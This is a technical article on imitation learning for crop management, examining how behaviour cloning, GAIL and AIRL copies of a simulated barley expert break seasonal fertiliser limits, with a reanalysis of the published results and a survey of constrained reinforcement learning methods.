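# Breaking resource limits by imitation: behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL under hard nutrient limits

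## Background: learning to manage a crop by copying an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. The expert may be a person, such as a driver whose steering a car records, or another program. Researchers have used the method widely in robotics and self-driving cars, but it came later to crop management. When Tao, Zhao and colleagues wrote *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022), they knew of no earlier attempt to use it there.

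Experts often work under limits, such as a farmer's maximum amount of fertiliser per hectare. A recording of the farmer's season contains the doses but not the limit, so a program trained to copy the farmer may exceed it. In the one direct test, which used a crop simulator, Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025, *WOFOSTGym*) applied three imitation methods to an expert with no recorded violations of its fertiliser and water limits, and all three copies went over the limits.

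Real farms face such limits because nitrate from fields seeps into groundwater and feeds algal blooms in rivers, lakes and seas. The Nitrates Directive caps livestock manure at 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare per year in the European Union's nitrate vulnerable zones, the land that drains into polluted or threatened waters (European Commission, *Nitrates*). A February 2026 amendment, *Commission Directive (EU) 2026/288*, lets member states allow up to 80 kg more from certain processed manures. Solow and colleagues set a much lower fertiliser limit for their simulated barley field, 20 kg per hectare per season, and limited water to 20 cm. They did not tie these limits to any particular law.

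### A barley field as a decision problem

For a single field of barley between sowing and harvest, the *state* on a given day is everything that affects what happens next: how far the crop has developed, how much leaf and root it has, how much water and nitrogen the soil holds, and the weather. Nobody can measure all of this. The *observation* is the part that reaches the decision-maker, and the *action* is what they then do, such as applying a dose of nitrogen.

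A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. The *Prespecified Policies* page of the WOFOST-Gym simulator's documentation has a simple example, a few lines long, that applies a fixed dose of nitrogen unless the total applied so far is above a threshold. This rule can overshoot because it checks the total before adding the dose. With a threshold of 20 kg and doses of 8 kg, it applies nitrogen at totals of 0, 8 and 16 kg, and stops only when the total reaches 24 kg. The policies in the barley experiment are neural networks, whose rules are stored in many numerical weights, so nobody can find a fault in them by reading a few lines of code.

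An *episode* is one complete run of the problem, here one season. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, and training aims to maximise the total over the season. For a crop, the natural starting point is yield, from which the designer can subtract other things, such as a charge for every kilogram of fertiliser.

### The simulator

A crop growth model is a program that calculates how a crop develops each day from the weather, the soil, the traits of the variety and what the farmer applies. WOFOST, short for World Food Studies, is an established model that people use to predict yields and to estimate how much more food existing farmland could produce. The university's environmental research institute is one of its maintainers, according to Wageningen University & Research's *WOFOST* page. In the model, daily temperature drives the crop's development stage, which determines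 how the plant divides new growth among its organs. A shortage of water or nutrients reduces that growth. Barley's storage organs are its grains, so their final weight is the yield.

Models of this kind normally require the user to fix the whole season's management before the run starts, as Tao and colleagues point out. A learning program needs to decide as the season goes along. WOFOSTGym solves this by putting WOFOST behind Gym, a standard programming interface through which a learning algorithm exchanges actions and observations with a simulated environment. WOFOST-Gym's *Reward Wrappers* page sets out what happens in one step:

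1. The policy picks an action, and the simulator applies the corresponding dose.
2. The crop model runs forward to the next decision, using the weather for that place and year.
3. The simulator returns a new observation and a reward.
4. If the crop has finished or the season's end date has arrived, the episode stops.

A step is one day by default, though the user can lengthen it to a week or more.

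Internally the simulator tracks 210 quantities, 203 for crop and soil and 7 for weather. The policy receives only a few of them. In Solow and colleagues' experiments the standard observation consists of:

- the development stage and the weight of the storage organs;
- the total nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water applied so far;
- soil moisture, and the nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium in the subsoil;
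- sunlight, average temperature and rainfall.

That makes 13 values. The default list in WOFOST-Gym's *Environment Configuration* has 15 because it also includes the number of days elapsed and a marker for whether the crop has finished.

The four running totals matter most for a seasonal limit. How much of a 20 kg allowance is left depends on every dose since sowing, so a policy can work it out from the running total but not from today's weather and soil moisture. A policy with the standard observation therefore has the information it needs to stop in time, and a copy's going over the limit cannot be explained by a missing measurement.

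The policy chooses from 16 actions: four amounts each of nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and water. Each action applies a single input, so giving both nitrogen and water takes two steps. The policy can also apply nothing. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs on the same simulator, lists "do nothing" as a seventeenth option. Dose sizes are configurable, and they affect how many doses fit within the limit. *AgriManager*'s nutrient doses are 20, 40, 60 and 80 kg per hectare. On a field with a 20 kg limit, the smallest of these would use up the season's allowance, and any second dose would be a violation.

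### Training an expert to respect a limit

The expert in the barley experiment is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Its policy starts out acting more or less at random and runs through many seasons. After each batch of experience, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. Nobody supplies the right action for any given day. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps each adjustment small so that one misleading batch cannot wreck the policy.

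This kind of learning is hard to apply to farming. Fertiliser affects the harvest only months later, by which time the policy has taken many other actions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to the result. Training can take millions of episodes. Solow and colleagues timed a 155-step maize season in their simulator at about a third of a second, so simulating a million seasons would take roughly four days. A real field gives one season at a time, and a policy still in training could kill the crop or degrade the soil.

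A designer can make the expert respect a limit by subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the season's total exceeds that limit. If the penalty outweighs anything the extra fertiliser could add to the harvest, the policy with the highest reward will stay under the limit. Solow and colleagues tested this with limits of 80 kg of fertiliser per hectare and 40 cm of water. The trained policies received more reward than a simple rule that applied nitrogen and water until it reached the same limits. The rule kept to the limits but took no account of timing, and better timing is the reason to train an expert.

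A penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. In another test, they trained PPO to grow potatoes with a penalty of 10,000 whenever nutrients ran off the field, which happens when rain or irrigation arrives while fertiliser is on the surface. The policies did better when their observations included both the rainfall and the fertiliser on the surface, but even then the average number of runoff days stayed above zero.

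Solow and colleagues report that PPO maximised the barley expert's yield "subject to strict limits", but they do not explain how the limits were imposed. They probably used a penalty like the one in their other tests. Either way, the imitator does not receive the expert's reward. A *demonstration* records the expert's observations and actions over one season but no penalties, so an imitator can learn about the limit only from how the expert behaved near it.

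### Why copy an expert that already exists

Even an expert that works well may be worth copying, because it can't always be used directly. When the expert is an experienced grower, there is no program to install, only recordings to learn from. When the expert is a program, the usual difficulty is that it depends on measurements that exist only inside the simulator.

Tao and colleagues faced this problem with maize. They used a different crop model, DSSAT, and trained an expert by reinforcement learning on 28 variables, including the soil's daily nitrate loss and the crop's daily nitrogen uptake, which farmers cannot readily measure. Twelve of the 28, such as rainfall, temperature, growth stage and soil water, were practical to measure on a farm. When they ran reinforcement learning again with only those twelve, every policy ended up applying no fertiliser and no water, whatever settings they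 tried. So they recorded the 28-variable expert and trained a second policy to reproduce its actions from the twelve variables.

On a simulated field in Florida, the copy nearly matched the expert, earning a profit of $1,408 per hectare against $1,425, while a schedule from a local production guide earned $984. With realistic errors in temperature, rainfall, soil moisture and other readings all at once, the copy's average profit fell by about 16% but was still above the guide's. These results all come from simulation, with no field trial.

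Profit hides something that matters for limits, though. The Florida copy applied the same 200 kg of nitrogen as its expert, but it used 138 litres of water per square metre where the expert had used 120. Nobody had set a limit on water, so this cost the copy very little. Had there been a cap at 120, the expert would have met it exactly and the copy would have overshot by 15%, with a profit barely 1% lower to show for it. A close match in reward is therefore weak evidence that a copy keeps to its expert's limits. (In a second Florida experiment, with a reward that also penalised nitrate losses, the copy matched its expert exactly on both inputs, so the drift is not inevitable.)

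The choice of measurements also matters. Tao and colleagues' twelve variables include the total nitrogen applied so far but not the total water. A policy limited to these variables could only roughly estimate how much of a water allowance was left, using the date and the state of the soil.

In a related experiment in WOFOST, Gui and colleagues trained a language model to manage maize for profit, then withheld different groups of readings from it. On a scale where applying nothing scores 0 and a standard set of agronomic rules scores 1, the model scored between 4.4 and 5.4 without its record of past inputs, about the same as with everything available. Without the soil's nutrient and moisture readings, it scored 0.9. The record of past inputs is therefore nearly dispensable when profit is the only goal, but under a seasonal cap it would be the reading the policy needed most. Someone who chose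 sensors by their effect on profit could easily leave it out.

### Three methods of imitation

Solow and colleagues tested three methods, which differ mainly in whether the learner gets to practise.

*Behaviour cloning* (BC), which Tao and colleagues also used, trains a policy to reproduce the action the expert took for each observation in the demonstrations. The learner makes no trial runs, so it never sees the consequences of its own mistakes during training.

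*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains the learner against a classifier, a second program that learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The learner practises in the simulator and earns reward when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. In the barley experiment, PPO uses this reward to adjust the learner.

Like GAIL, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) trains a policy against a classifier, but the classifier is built so that researchers can extract a reward function from it afterwards. This function estimates what the expert was trying to achieve, and researchers could in principle use it to train a new policy under different conditions, such as another soil or climate.

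## What a hard limit is and how breaking one is counted

A limit of 20 kg of nitrogen per hectare can apply to every season or only to the average across seasons. A policy can meet the average limit and still exceed 20 kg in many seasons, so it matters which version a training method enforces.

### Three kinds of constraint

Suppose a season has n steps and the policy applies cₜ kilograms of nitrogen at step t. The season's total is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, and the limit is d, here 20 kg. The total varies between seasons because the weather varies and because a policy may choose its actions partly at random. Researchers constrain it in three main ways:

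- A *hard limit* requires P(C ≤ d) = 1. Every season must comply. The technical literature often calls this an "almost sure" constraint.
- A *chance constraint* requires P(C > d) ≤ δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. Up to 5% of seasons may then go over, by any amount.
- An *expected-cost constraint* requires E[C] ≤ d, where E[C] is the average total over all the seasons the policy could produce. Single seasons may go over as long as others make up for them.

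Research on safe reinforcement learning usually uses expected cost, and its standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a threshold d for the average total cost. The task is then to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where R is the total reward and C is the total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say the model is popular because costs add up over an episode just as rewards do. An algorithm can therefore subtract the cost, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward and train as usual.

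A hard limit can be written as an expected-cost constraint by requiring the average number of violation-days per season, rather than the average kilograms applied, to stay at zero. Let V be the number of days in a season on which the policy applies more after reaching the limit. When kilograms are averaged, a frugal season can offset a heavy one. V is never negative, so its average can be zero only if V is zero in every season. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses this step in a proof.

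### Why a compliant average proves little

Take a policy whose observation lacks the running total. On each of 100 days it applies 2 kg with probability 0.08, whatever it has applied before. It gives 8 doses in an average season, so its mean total is 16 kg, well within the limit. A season goes over 20 kg if it contains 11 or more doses. The probability of exactly k doses is

P(k) = (100 choose k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

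and so the probability of going over is

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(10)] ≈ 0.176.

About 17.6% of seasons exceed the limit. With a daily probability of 0.10, the mean would be exactly 20 kg, which still satisfies the expected-cost constraint, but about 42% of seasons would exceed the limit. Reducing the probability to 0.05 lowers the mean to 10 kg, half the allowance, and about 1.1% of seasons still exceed the limit.

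A policy can average 16 kg and still break the limit in most seasons. For example, one that applied 22 kg in 8 of every 11 seasons and nothing in the other 3 would break it 73% of the time.

Trained policies show the same gap. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated car to drive to a goal with a safety-cost budget of 25 per episode. Three of the policies were constrained only on average cost. Their mean costs were 19.2, 21.1 and 24.4, all within budget, but they exceeded the budget in 29%, 33% and 36% of episodes, respectively.

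Violations can also be systematic. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, tested average-cost methods on balancing a double pendulum whose motion has no randomness. The trained policies kept costs low from some starting positions but failed to control them from others. A fertiliser policy could similarly stay under the limit on rich soils and exceed it on poor ones.

Imitation methods can have the same weakness. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, Varakantham and Cheng, 2024) requires the copy's average cost to be no higher than the expert's. If an expert applied exactly 16 kg every season, the random policy above would meet this requirement.

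### Single doses, running totals and the weather

Some limits apply to a single action, and others apply to a running total. *To Measure or Not* (2025) describes a program that fertilises wheat in weekly doses of 0 to 60 kg of nitrogen per hectare, with a cap of 200 kg for the season based on Dutch rules. Four doses of 60 kg would total 240 kg and break the cap, even though each dose is within the weekly limit. Checking a dose against the cap therefore requires knowing how much nitrogen has already been applied that season.

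Limits can also apply to either an input or an outcome. The policy chooses how much fertiliser to apply, so it can always stay within a fertiliser limit by applying no more. Nutrient runoff also depends on rain. In the potato test, where Solow and colleagues penalised runoff, a policy could apply fertiliser on a dry day and incur a violation when it rained the next day.

Castellano and colleagues define a quantity, the *minimal budget*, that makes this difference exact. The minimal budget of an action is the smallest remaining allowance with which the policy can take that action and still be certain of complying. It equals the harm done at this step plus the least allowance the policy would need afterwards, in the worst outcome that could follow. For a fertiliser limit, the minimal budget of a 2 kg dose is 2 kg, because the policy can apply nothing for the rest of the season. With a runoff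 limit, once fertiliser lies on the surface and rain is possible, even doing nothing may end in a violation. If rain is always possible, the only way to guarantee zero runoff is never to fertilise, so a chance constraint is more sensible for runoff. The barley limits are on inputs, so the policy can comply with them whatever the weather.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Castellano and colleagues also prove that a policy needs a record of the running total. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode, and it may cause at most Δ units of damage. The best plan is to go left Δ times and then right, but a policy based only on the agent's current position can't follow it, because it has no record of how many times the agent has gone left. The only such policy that is certain to stay within the limit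 goes right immediately and earns the least. Similarly, the random fertiliser policy is certain to avoid a violation only if its daily probability of applying fertiliser is zero.

The remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. It starts at b₁ = d, and each dose reduces it:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ

Doses are never negative, so the season's total stays within d exactly when no dose exceeds what is left of the limit (cₜ ≤ bₜ at every step). This turns one limit on the season into a series of limits on single actions, a result that Wachi and colleagues give in general form. If the random policy were given bₜ and stopped dosing when bₜ reached zero, no season would exceed 20 kg, and the mean would fall only from 16 kg to about 15.2 kg.

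The method is often associated with *Sauté RL* by Sootla and colleagues, though Castellano and colleagues posted theirs two months earlier, and Sootla and colleagues trace the idea to a 2005 paper in control theory. *Sauté RL* contributed a version that works with almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. It is a layer of code around the environment that adds the remaining budget to the observation and replaces the normal reward with a large penalty whenever the budget is below zero. In a pendulum task, three algorithms with this layer, including PPO, stayed within budget in every test run, while the average-cost methods did not. On a harder robot-navigation task, a few runs with the layer still went over budget.

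Sootla and colleagues then removed the budget from the observation and kept the penalty. On the double pendulum, the policy left much of its budget unspent and did worse at the task. On the single pendulum, the removal made little difference because every run started from nearly the same position and spent its budget at a similar rate. A crop policy without a running total could likewise perform well in tests on similar years.

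Later work has mostly kept the budget in the state and changed how the limit is enforced. Moghimi and Ávila Pires penalise only the expected amount over budget, so the policy can use its full allowance without penalty. This cut the share of episodes over budget in the car task to 9%, and to under 1% when they trained a policy for that budget alone. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use the remaining budget to discard unsafe actions before the policy chooses. They point out that tracking the exact remainder is enough only when actions have predictable results. Otherwise an unlucky step can leave less budget than even the most careful continuation is expected to use. This problem doesn't arise with fertiliser limits, because the size of a dose is known in advance and applying nothing is always an option.

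Showing the barley policies their remaining budget would give them no new information, since they already observe their running totals. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, found that showing language models a budget is not enough to keep them within it. They told models at every turn how much of a budget remained, for example in tokens, the units of text a model generates. Before further training, the larger of their two models stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of the episodes. Training with penalties for exceeding the budget substantially improved compliance.

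### Counting violations

A hard limit is either kept or broken, but a comparison of policies that break it needs a measure of how badly. Solow and colleagues count violation-days. Other options are the kilograms applied above the limit and the share of seasons with any violation. These can put the same policies in different orders. Suppose that three policies each run for ten seasons and go over 20 kg only as follows:

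| Policy | What it does after reaching 20 kg | Violation-days | Kilograms over | Seasons with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One extra dose of 20 kg, in one season | 1 | 20 | 10% |
| B | One extra dose of 2 kg, in each of four seasons | 4 | 8 | 40% |
| C | Six extra doses of 1 kg, all in one season | 6 | 6 | 10% |

Policy A is best by violation-days and worst by kilograms, and policy C is the reverse. By share of seasons, A and C tie and B is worst.

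Reversals like this occur in real results. Of the car policies with a constraint on average cost, one went over budget in 32.6% of episodes, by an average of 28.6 in those episodes. Another went over more often, in 36.4% of episodes, but by an average of only 21.0. Averaged over all episodes, the excess is about 9.3 for the policy with fewer violations and 7.6 for the one with more.

For a legal cap, the natural measure is the share of seasons with a breach, since even a small excess breaks the law. Kilograms over the limit are closer to the environmental harm. Violation-days are the hardest to interpret because they depend on dose size. An excess of 8 kg counts as one violation-day if the policy applies it all at once and four if it uses 2 kg doses. Solow and colleagues also define violation-days as days on which the policy applied excess nutrients "after the threshold was reached", which,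 read literally, leaves out the dose that crosses the limit. A policy that goes from 16 kg to 24 kg in one dose and then stops would have no violation-days, despite being 4 kg over.

The share of seasons with a violation cannot exceed the average number of violation-days per season, because each such season contains at least one violation-day. The random policy averages about 0.39 violation-days per season, so at most about 39% of its seasons can contain one, and the actual share is 17.6%. This upper bound is loose, but it helps when a study publishes only averages, as the barley study does.

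No number of test seasons can prove that a policy obeys a hard limit. Solow and colleagues averaged their barley results over 15 seasons. The random policy would complete 15 seasons without a violation about 5.5% of the time, and such a result rules out only violation rates above about 18%, with 95% confidence. Compliance can be proved only from the policy's rule or from a mechanism that blocks excess doses.

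### Why a finite penalty only approximates a hard limit

When a limit is only a penalty in the reward, as in the tests by Solow and colleagues, the simulator still applies whatever dose the policy outputs.

An infinite penalty would be equivalent to a hard limit, because any policy with a chance of breaking the limit would have an infinitely bad average reward. Computers cannot train on infinite rewards, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite penalty, and they prove that the best achievable result approaches that of the infinite penalty as the finite one grows. With any finite penalty, taking a small enough risk can still increase a policy's expected reward. Suppose a dose would add 300 kg to the harvest, with a 1% chance of runoff and a penalty of 10,000 if runoff occurs. The average penalty is 100, so the policy with the highest expected reward applies the dose. The penalty would have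 to exceed 30,000 to change that, or 300,000 if the chance of runoff were 0.1%.

For an input limit, this problem disappears in theory, because the policy itself chooses whether to go over. But training rarely finds the exact best policy. If the penalty is 10,000 points, a policy that goes over in one season out of 1,000 loses an average of only 10 points a season, which is hard to detect when yields vary by hundreds of kilograms from year to year.

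Raising the penalty can backfire. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found fewer runs over budget as they raised it from 0 to 100, but more extreme runs again at 10,000 and 100,000. The differences were small, and the team attributes the increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in that task lay between 0 and 1.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also object that Sauté's penalty is the same however far the policy exceeds the limit. A policy that is 50 kg over gains nothing by cutting the excess to 5 kg, so the penalty gives training little signal for reducing an overrun. This is plausible, but Lamb and colleagues' results suggest that it is not a serious drawback in practice. Of the ten budget-based rewards they compared, a fixed penalty for any overspending generally gave the best compliance, and its overruns were comparatively small. It also led to fewer successes on some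 tasks that other rewards completed within budget, perhaps because the models acted hesitantly near the limit. None of the ten produced perfect compliance across every budget and task.

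## The barley experiment: one expert, three imitators

Solow and colleagues tested on barley whether standard imitation methods could reproduce a PPO expert in a crop simulator. BC, GAIL and AIRL each learned from 100 recorded seasons of the expert's decisions, made under limits of 20 kg of fertiliser per hectare and 20 cm of water. They then measured yield, inputs and violation-days for the expert and the three imitators, averaged over 15 seasons.

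The imitators were standard versions of the three methods from an open-source library, and none has a setting for a limit. The expert's limits probably came from a penalty, since the simulator has a ready-made one for fertiliser and irrigation thresholds. According to WOFOST-Gym's *Environment Creation*, a user selects it by name when starting a run. The imitators would not receive any such penalty.

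The full results are below. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much seasons typically differ from the average.

| Policy | Yield (kg/ha) | Violation-days per season | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Phosphorus (kg/ha) | Potassium (kg/ha) | Water (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (PPO) | 4376 ± 805 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 16.53 ± 3.3 | 6.13 ± 2.47 | 14.53 ± 3.46 | 3.33 ± 0.83 |
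| BC | 4598 ± 790 | 0.33 ± 0.6 | 16.8 ± 3.56 | 6.53 ± 3.38 | 14.67 ± 2.98 | 4.3 ± 1.25 |
| GAIL | 2647 ± 562 | 0.67 ± 0.94 | 8.93 ± 2.72 | 9.47 ± 4.10 | 19.87 ± 4.29 | 4.00 ± 1.13 |
| AIRL | 2975 ± 335 | 4.53 ± 2.33 | 28.93 ± 5.56 | 2.67 ± 2.02 | 4.40 ± 2.65 | 1.80 ± 0.93 |

BC came closest to the expert, which surprised Solow and colleagues. The absolute differences between its average use of each of the three nutrients and the expert's add up to only 0.8 kg, compared with 16.3 kg for GAIL and 26.0 kg for AIRL. BC's yield was 222 kg (5%) above the expert's, but this gap may be chance because it is smaller than its standard error of about 300 kg. GAIL's yield was 40% below the expert's and AIRL's was 32% below, and both gaps are far too large to be chance variation between seasons.

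BC's averages were almost the same as the expert's, and it still went over the limit.

### Which limit the copies broke

Solow and colleagues discuss the table only briefly and do not say whether the 20 kg limit covers all fertiliser together or each nutrient separately. The expert's nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium add up to 37.2 kg in an average season, nearly twice the limit, yet it had no violation-days, so the limit cannot be on the combined total and probably applies to each nutrient separately.

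GAIL's results also rule out a limit on nitrogen alone. With 15 seasons, no season can lie more than √14, or about 3.74, standard deviations from the average. GAIL's nitrogen can therefore never have exceeded 8.93 + 3.74 × 2.72 ≈ 19.1 kg, yet it still had violation-days. Most likely, each nutrient had a separate limit of 20 kg, which would be easy to set up because the simulator keeps a running total for each one (WOFOST-Gym).

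The same calculation shows that no copy broke the 20 cm water limit. BC used the most water, but it cannot have used as much as 10 cm in any season. On average it used 29% more than the expert. The maize copy in Florida also used more water than its expert, though it matched the expert's nitrogen use. A limit of 4 cm would have been above the expert's average water use and below BC's, but the 20 cm limit was too loose to test the copies.

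For each copy, the table also shows which nutrient was responsible:

- AIRL's excess was nitrogen. Its average of 28.9 kg is well over the limit, while its phosphorus and potassium can never have come near 20 kg.
- GAIL's excess was mainly potassium. It averaged 19.9 kg, almost exactly the limit, so ordinary variation between seasons would often take it over.
- BC's excess was probably mostly nitrogen, its most heavily used nutrient. Its phosphorus can't have reached 20 kg in any season.

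An evaluation that applied an expected-cost constraint of 20 kg to each nutrient would have approved BC and GAIL, because all their averages are below the limit. Only AIRL exceeds it on average.

### How many seasons went over

Solow and colleagues do not report the share of seasons with a violation, but the table gives enough to work it out for BC. An average of 0.33 violation-days over 15 seasons is a total of 5, which could be spread in several ways:

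- One violation-day in each of five seasons gives a standard deviation of 0.47.
- Two in one season and one in each of three others gives 0.60.
- Any arrangement within three seasons or fewer gives at least 0.70.

BC's violation-days have a reported standard deviation of 0.6, so it broke the limit in 4 of its 15 seasons. GAIL had 10 violation-days with a standard deviation of 0.94, which is possible only if they fell in five or six seasons. AIRL had 68 with a standard deviation of 2.33. It broke the limit in at least 12 seasons, because fitting 68 violation-days into 11 or fewer would give a standard deviation of at least 2.75.

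We can work out the dose sizes in a similar way. Multiplying the expert's average nitrogen, 16.53 kg, by 15 gives a total of 248 kg. Multiplying the other eleven nutrient averages by 15 also gives even whole numbers, within rounding. If the simulator dosed fertiliser in 1 kg steps, about half of the totals would be odd, and the chance of all twelve being even would be about 1 in 4,000. The doses were therefore almost certainly multiples of 2 kg. The policies had four dose sizes, so if these went up in equal steps, they were 2, 4, 6 and 8 kg.

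AIRL exceeded the nitrogen limit by an average of 8.9 kg per season, with an average of 4.5 violation-days. That is about 2 kg per violation-day, which is the smallest dose, so AIRL evidently kept adding small amounts after reaching the limit. The nitrogen totals vary more between seasons than repeated 2 kg doses would produce, so some doses were probably larger, and a few seasons probably finished under the limit.

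| Policy | Violation-days in 15 seasons | Seasons over the limit (inferred) | Share of seasons | Main nutrient over the limit (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 0% | none |
| BC | 5 | 4 | 27% | nitrogen |
| GAIL | 10 | 5 or 6 | 33–40% | potassium |
| AIRL | 68 | at least 12 | at least 80% | nitrogen |

GAIL had twice as many violation-days as BC but only one or two more seasons over the limit. For a farmer penalised for each season in breach, the two would be about equally risky. If BC's five excess doses were all of the smallest size, they came to 10 kg over 15 seasons, or only about 0.7 kg a season, but BC still breached the limit in more than a quarter of seasons.

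The true number of seasons over the limit may be higher than the table above shows. The published definition of a violation-day does not make clear whether the dose that crosses the limit counts, and the WOFOST-Gym documentation does not show the comparison that its threshold penalty uses. This does not matter for doses of 2 kg, because the total lands exactly on 20 kg and the next dose counts under either reading. Only larger doses could have gone uncounted.

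### More nitrogen and less grain

AIRL broke the fertiliser limit, applying 75% more nitrogen than the expert, but harvested about a third less grain.

The four policies applied almost the same weight of fertiliser overall, between 36.0 and 38.3 kg in an average season. They divided it very differently:

| Policy | Total of the three nutrients (kg/ha) | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
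| Expert | 37.2 | 44% | 16% | 39% |
| BC | 38.0 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| GAIL | 38.3 | 23% | 25% | 52% |
| AIRL | 36.0 | 80% | 7% | 12% |

BC reproduced the expert's mixture almost exactly. GAIL and AIRL seem to have learned how much fertiliser to apply in total, but not the mixture. With only three imitators, the agreement on the total could be a coincidence. If it is not, GAIL and AIRL would have appeared to comply much better with a limit on combined fertiliser, set slightly above the expert's use, than they do with separate limits.

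The mixtures may also explain the poor yields. In the crop model, a shortage of any of the three nutrients can limit growth. AIRL gave less than half the expert's phosphorus and less than a third of its potassium, so extra nitrogen may have done little for growth. It may even have reduced the grain yield, because Solow and colleagues modified WOFOST so that the plant puts more of its growth into stems and leaves and less into grain when too much fertiliser builds up on the soil surface. GAIL gave only about half the expert's nitrogen. Timing could also have contributed, but the published figures do not include the dates of the doses.

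The barley test has no unfertilised field for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the fertiliser helped. If such a field yielded about 2,600 kg, GAIL's 38 kg of fertiliser did not raise the yield. Gui and colleagues include a policy that does nothing in their own tests for this reason. When they trained PPO in the same simulator to maximise profit across several crops, its average result was worse than applying no inputs. Their reward subtracted the cost of inputs and they gave PPO fairly little training, so the result does not carry over directly to barley. But GAIL and AIRL rely on PPO to improve their policies, and part of their failure may come from too little training. Solow and colleagues say they tuned their reinforcement-learning algorithms but mention no tuning of the imitators.

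### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that AIRL breaks the limit more often than the expert is strong, but the evidence that BC does is weaker. Suppose that BC and the expert were equally likely to break the limit, and that the 4 seasons in violation were distributed at random among the 30 that the two policies ran. There would be about a 5% chance that all four were BC's and another 5% chance that all four were the expert's. Fisher's exact test adds these chances to give a two-sided p-value of about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same test gives about 0.04 for GAIL if it broke the limit in five seasons, 0.02 if it did so in six, and about 0.00001 for AIRL.

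One violation is enough to show that a policy does not comply with a hard limit, so BC failed whatever the p-value. It is less certain that the expert complies. Its 15 clean seasons are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 18%, and BC's violations in 4 of 15 seasons are compatible with a rate of about 8% to 55%, so the two policies could have the same true rate. If both broke the limit in 13% of seasons, for instance, the expert would still complete 15 clean seasons about 12% of the time, and BC would be an accurate copy of an expert that sometimes exceeds the limit.

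The 100 demonstration seasons could have settled this, but Solow and colleagues do not say whether they were all free of violations. An expert with a 13% violation rate would have produced about 13 demonstration seasons with violations. If there were none, the expert would have 115 seasons in total without a violation, and the p-value for BC would fall from 0.10 to about 0.0001.

Longer tests would also have taken little time. Ruling out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence requires about 300 seasons without a violation. The simulator can run that many in under two minutes at the speed Solow and colleagues measured for maize.

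The paper also reports no repeated training runs, a weakness that more seasons would not fix. Training a neural network involves chance, starting with its random initial weights, so a second GAIL policy trained on the same demonstrations might overuse a different nutrient or stay under the limit. The ± figures match what 15 individual seasons would produce, so they describe variation between seasons, not between training runs. Gui and colleagues trained every method three times and reported the spread between runs, which gives some protection against a lucky or unlucky run. It is unsafe to conclude from the barley results alone that AIRL generally breaks limits more often than GAIL, or that GAIL tends to overuse potassium.

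The choice of learners narrows the conclusion further. None of the three methods tested can represent a limit. The test leaves out methods designed to keep one, such as the method Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) built to follow constraints shown in demonstrations (*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*). Solow and colleagues present the result as a benchmark for research on adding constraints to imitation learning, which is fair.

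### Two tests without imitation

In two other experiments on limits in the same paper, the policies learned by reinforcement learning and received the penalty directly. These experiments help us judge how far to trust the barley expert, which probably learned the same way.

In the first experiment, trained policies earned more reward than a simple rule under limits of 80 kg of fertiliser and 40 cm of water. Solow and colleagues used the reward to judge compliance. A positive reward meant no violations, a negative one meant at least one, and anything below −100,000 meant more than five. This suggests a penalty of roughly 20,000 per violation.

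The reward scale can identify a violation in a single season but not in an average over many seasons, which is what the training curves show. If a policy receives a reward of 5,000 in a clean season and has one violation every ten seasons, which subtracts 20,000, its average reward is still 3,000. A positive average therefore shows that violations are uncommon but doesn't rule them out. The simple rule avoids violations because it is designed to stop at the limit. Solow and colleagues conclude from its lower reward that simple rules are not good enough, which is reasonable if the aim is yield. A grower who would lose a licence over a single breach might prefer the rule.

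The barley test did not compare the expert with a simple rule, so we don't know how much yield the expert gained over one, and the gain may not be large. In tests without limits, the trained policies clearly beat a fixed schedule of applying nitrogen and water every two weeks on wheat, but they did worse than a fixed monthly schedule on jujube, a fruit tree grown over three seasons.

The second experiment, the potato test, penalised nutrient runoff. Solow and colleagues trained PPO in four versions of it. One version included both rainfall and surface fertiliser in the observation, two hid one of them, and the last hid both. They then counted the days of runoff over 15 seasons.

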